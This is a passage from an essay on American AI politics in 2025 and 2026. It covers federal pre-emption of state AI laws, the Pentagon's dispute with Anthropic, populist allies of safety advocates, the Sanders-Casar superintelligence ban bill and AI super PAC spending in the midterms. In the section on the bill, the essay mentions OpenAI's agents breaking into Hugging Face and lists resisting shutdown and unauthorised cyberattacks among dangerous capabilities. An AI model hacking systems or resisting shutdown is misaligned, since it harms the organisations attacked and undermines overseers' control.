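That plan was an example of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, described the order as a promise that Sacks had made and that his allies now had to fulfil. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so they still needed Congress.

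State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. The White House published a national framework in March 2026 that again focused on overriding them. By then, Dispatches reports, Trump had made some concessions to public concern about child safety and electricity prices. In June he signed an order providing for a 30-day security analysis of the most powerful models before general release, though the review officials prepared in August was voluntary.

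Neither side was consistent about decentralised law. The Extropians had wanted many legal systems to compete, but the tech right now wanted the federal government to impose a single set of rules, which it expected to be light. Safety advocates defended the states' right to experiment, though many of them ultimately wanted one rule for the whole world.

Some advocates considered accepting pre-emption in exchange for a federal law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* objected that Democrats would want more exceptions than those everyone already accepted, such as child safety, and that each extra one would probably lose Republican votes. It also warned that advocates who abandoned their partners would confirm suspicions that they were "in bed with industry" and would find it harder to build coalitions later.

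### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic became much more serious on February 27, 2026, when Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Dispatches reports that they barred Anthropic and businesses that used its products from government contracts. The company had refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons beyond human control. Musk's xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model for classified military systems.

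The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but it does not justify punishing other companies for using Claude, the part of the decision that libertarians had most reason to oppose. The cypherpunks of the 1990s had feared a government that made companies help it watch citizens. Anthropic, which critics accused of statism, had refused to provide such help, and a president elected with the support of opponents of statism was punishing it.

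### New allies on the left and right

Opposition to the AI companies was growing in both parties. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, fought the ten-year ban on state AI laws. He and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) wrote that the backlash was creating "strange bedfellows". In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines smarter than people. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, opposed pre-emption because it wanted states to be able to protect children from chatbots.

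In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the meeting as part of a late turn towards the public by people who had long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction. As evidence that they needed help, it points to a March protest outside Anthropic's offices that drew at most a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI.

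These allies want things that safety advocates may not:

- **Left-wing populists** mostly object to who controls AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, summarises their view as being that the technology itself is not the problem. A government that took over the AI companies and shared out the profits might satisfy them, but Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill everyone whoever owned it.
- **Bannon** has campaigned for years for confrontation with China's government, so he is an unlikely supporter of a treaty that would send Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Joe Allen, who covers technology on Bannon's programme, has written a book attacking transhumanism. Yudkowsky hopes to use a halt to develop enhanced humans.
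- **Religious conservatives** often share that objection to altering human nature. Some would also want limits on chatbots' sexual content or their use as companions, whether or not this made extinction any less likely.
- **Labour groups** want to protect jobs, but they disagree about data centres. Teachers' unions have funded campaigns against the AI industry, while Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* notes that unions also defend data centres, which provide construction work.

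Anton Leicht, the policy writer who described Sacks's cheque, told Transformer that a movement that took on everyone's concerns might stop campaigning on extinction risk, and that a badly run one could waste the advocates' credibility as experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress would regulate AI anyway and would listen to whoever turned up. Both could be right. A ban on new data centres, for example, would slow American AI for a while, but companies could build them abroad, beyond the reach of American inspectors.

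Popular anger also brought a risk of violence that closed meetings with officials had not. On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media applauded it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill on September 3, 2026 and presented it on September 23. Casar wanted Democrats to become "AI populists" and complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*).

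*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Companies would also have to pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, have those capabilities removed, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

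Its definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. A system would qualify if it matched human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The disempowerment test resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, but the performance test requires only equality with humans. Current models already match people at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks make a broad range.

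The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits that are early signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is plausible because the sponsors' summary lists resisting shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. If one such trait were enough, the law would apply to existing models.

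Some safety advocates would see that as a reason to pass the bill, since they think companies should already have stopped. But a criminal law needs to make clear what people may not do, especially when the penalty is 20 years. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by setting numerical limits on training and letting people keep using most existing models.

Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter and has called for a federal AI agency, also opposed the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. The sponsors want other countries to join, but the American ban would take effect whether or not they did. MIRI's own treaty drafters estimate that stopping without China would gain only about six months. Reason reports that in November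 Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

### The money and the midterms

Both sides also organised for the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs. Safety groups spent $44.4 million and industry groups $27.9 million, although the safety side is sometimes assumed to have less money.

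| Campaign groups | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law overriding the states | Lost all its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm), Amodei and some Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules with support from both parties | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
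| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The most expensive contest between the two sides was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry helped to defeat an opponent but gained little on policy.

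Among the competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Gage also counts defeats for the group in competitive races in Montana and North Carolina. The group won in safe seats, where its money probably made no difference.

Public First supported four Democrats who won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a House seat in California. Among the Republicans it supported, Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska, but candidates in Texas, Alabama and Florida lost. Democrats won nearly everywhere, so these results are roughly what one would expect if the money had no effect.

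The populist groups' record is also less impressive than it looks. Gage counts eleven defeats among eleven targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so only ten people lost. Nine were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. That swing could explain the Republicans' defeats, but not that of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

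Another industry group, Innovation Council Action, had close ties to the administration. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that its directors included executives from Sacks's investment firm and an apparent political consultant who oversees Vance's relations with donors. Johnston had already named the group among those promoting the September attacks on safety advocates.

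Voters were hardest on data centres, rejecting the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Transformer's analysis of the results, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The two findings are compatible, because someone can care a lot about electricity bills and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

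Hashim thought strong legislation had become much more likely, perhaps including mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicted that AI would top the new Congress's agenda in January, with hearings and subpoenas. It noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It did not list extinction among these issues, which gives some support to Leicht's worry about what a broad coalition would leave out.

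Trump could still veto a bill. With the 55 Senate seats that WilmerHale counted, Democrats would need five Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and twelve to override a veto. Irwin and colleagues also expected the Democrats to split, because the party had won with many different kinds of candidates.

### Whether the advocates changed their politics

Members of the old circle seem to have changed their allies much more than their general politics. Yudkowsky met Sanders, a socialist senator, but still counts himself among the "liberaltarians". Zvi Mowshowitz has campaigned against shipping regulations while supporting AI rules. Neither has adopted Sanders's views on taxes or ownership, and supporting a ban on superintelligence doesn't require them to. Sanders and Bannon had never been libertarians about technology, so when they joined the campaign, its politics changed without anyone changing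 their views.

Some supporters of AI safety rules remain on the right or work with both parties. The economist Samuel Hammond works for a right-leaning think tank. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First, which has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. On December 1, Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) urged her fellow Democrats to act before 2028. The Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran wrote for the same series about winning the AI race safely. Many advocates may need Moran's vote even though they would reject his goal of winning a race.

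The coalition could still change its members' views over time. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, so its donors have less reason to keep funding a campaign in both parties. The populists also want to make AI companies' money a political liability, and Anthropic is the safety side's largest known source of such money.
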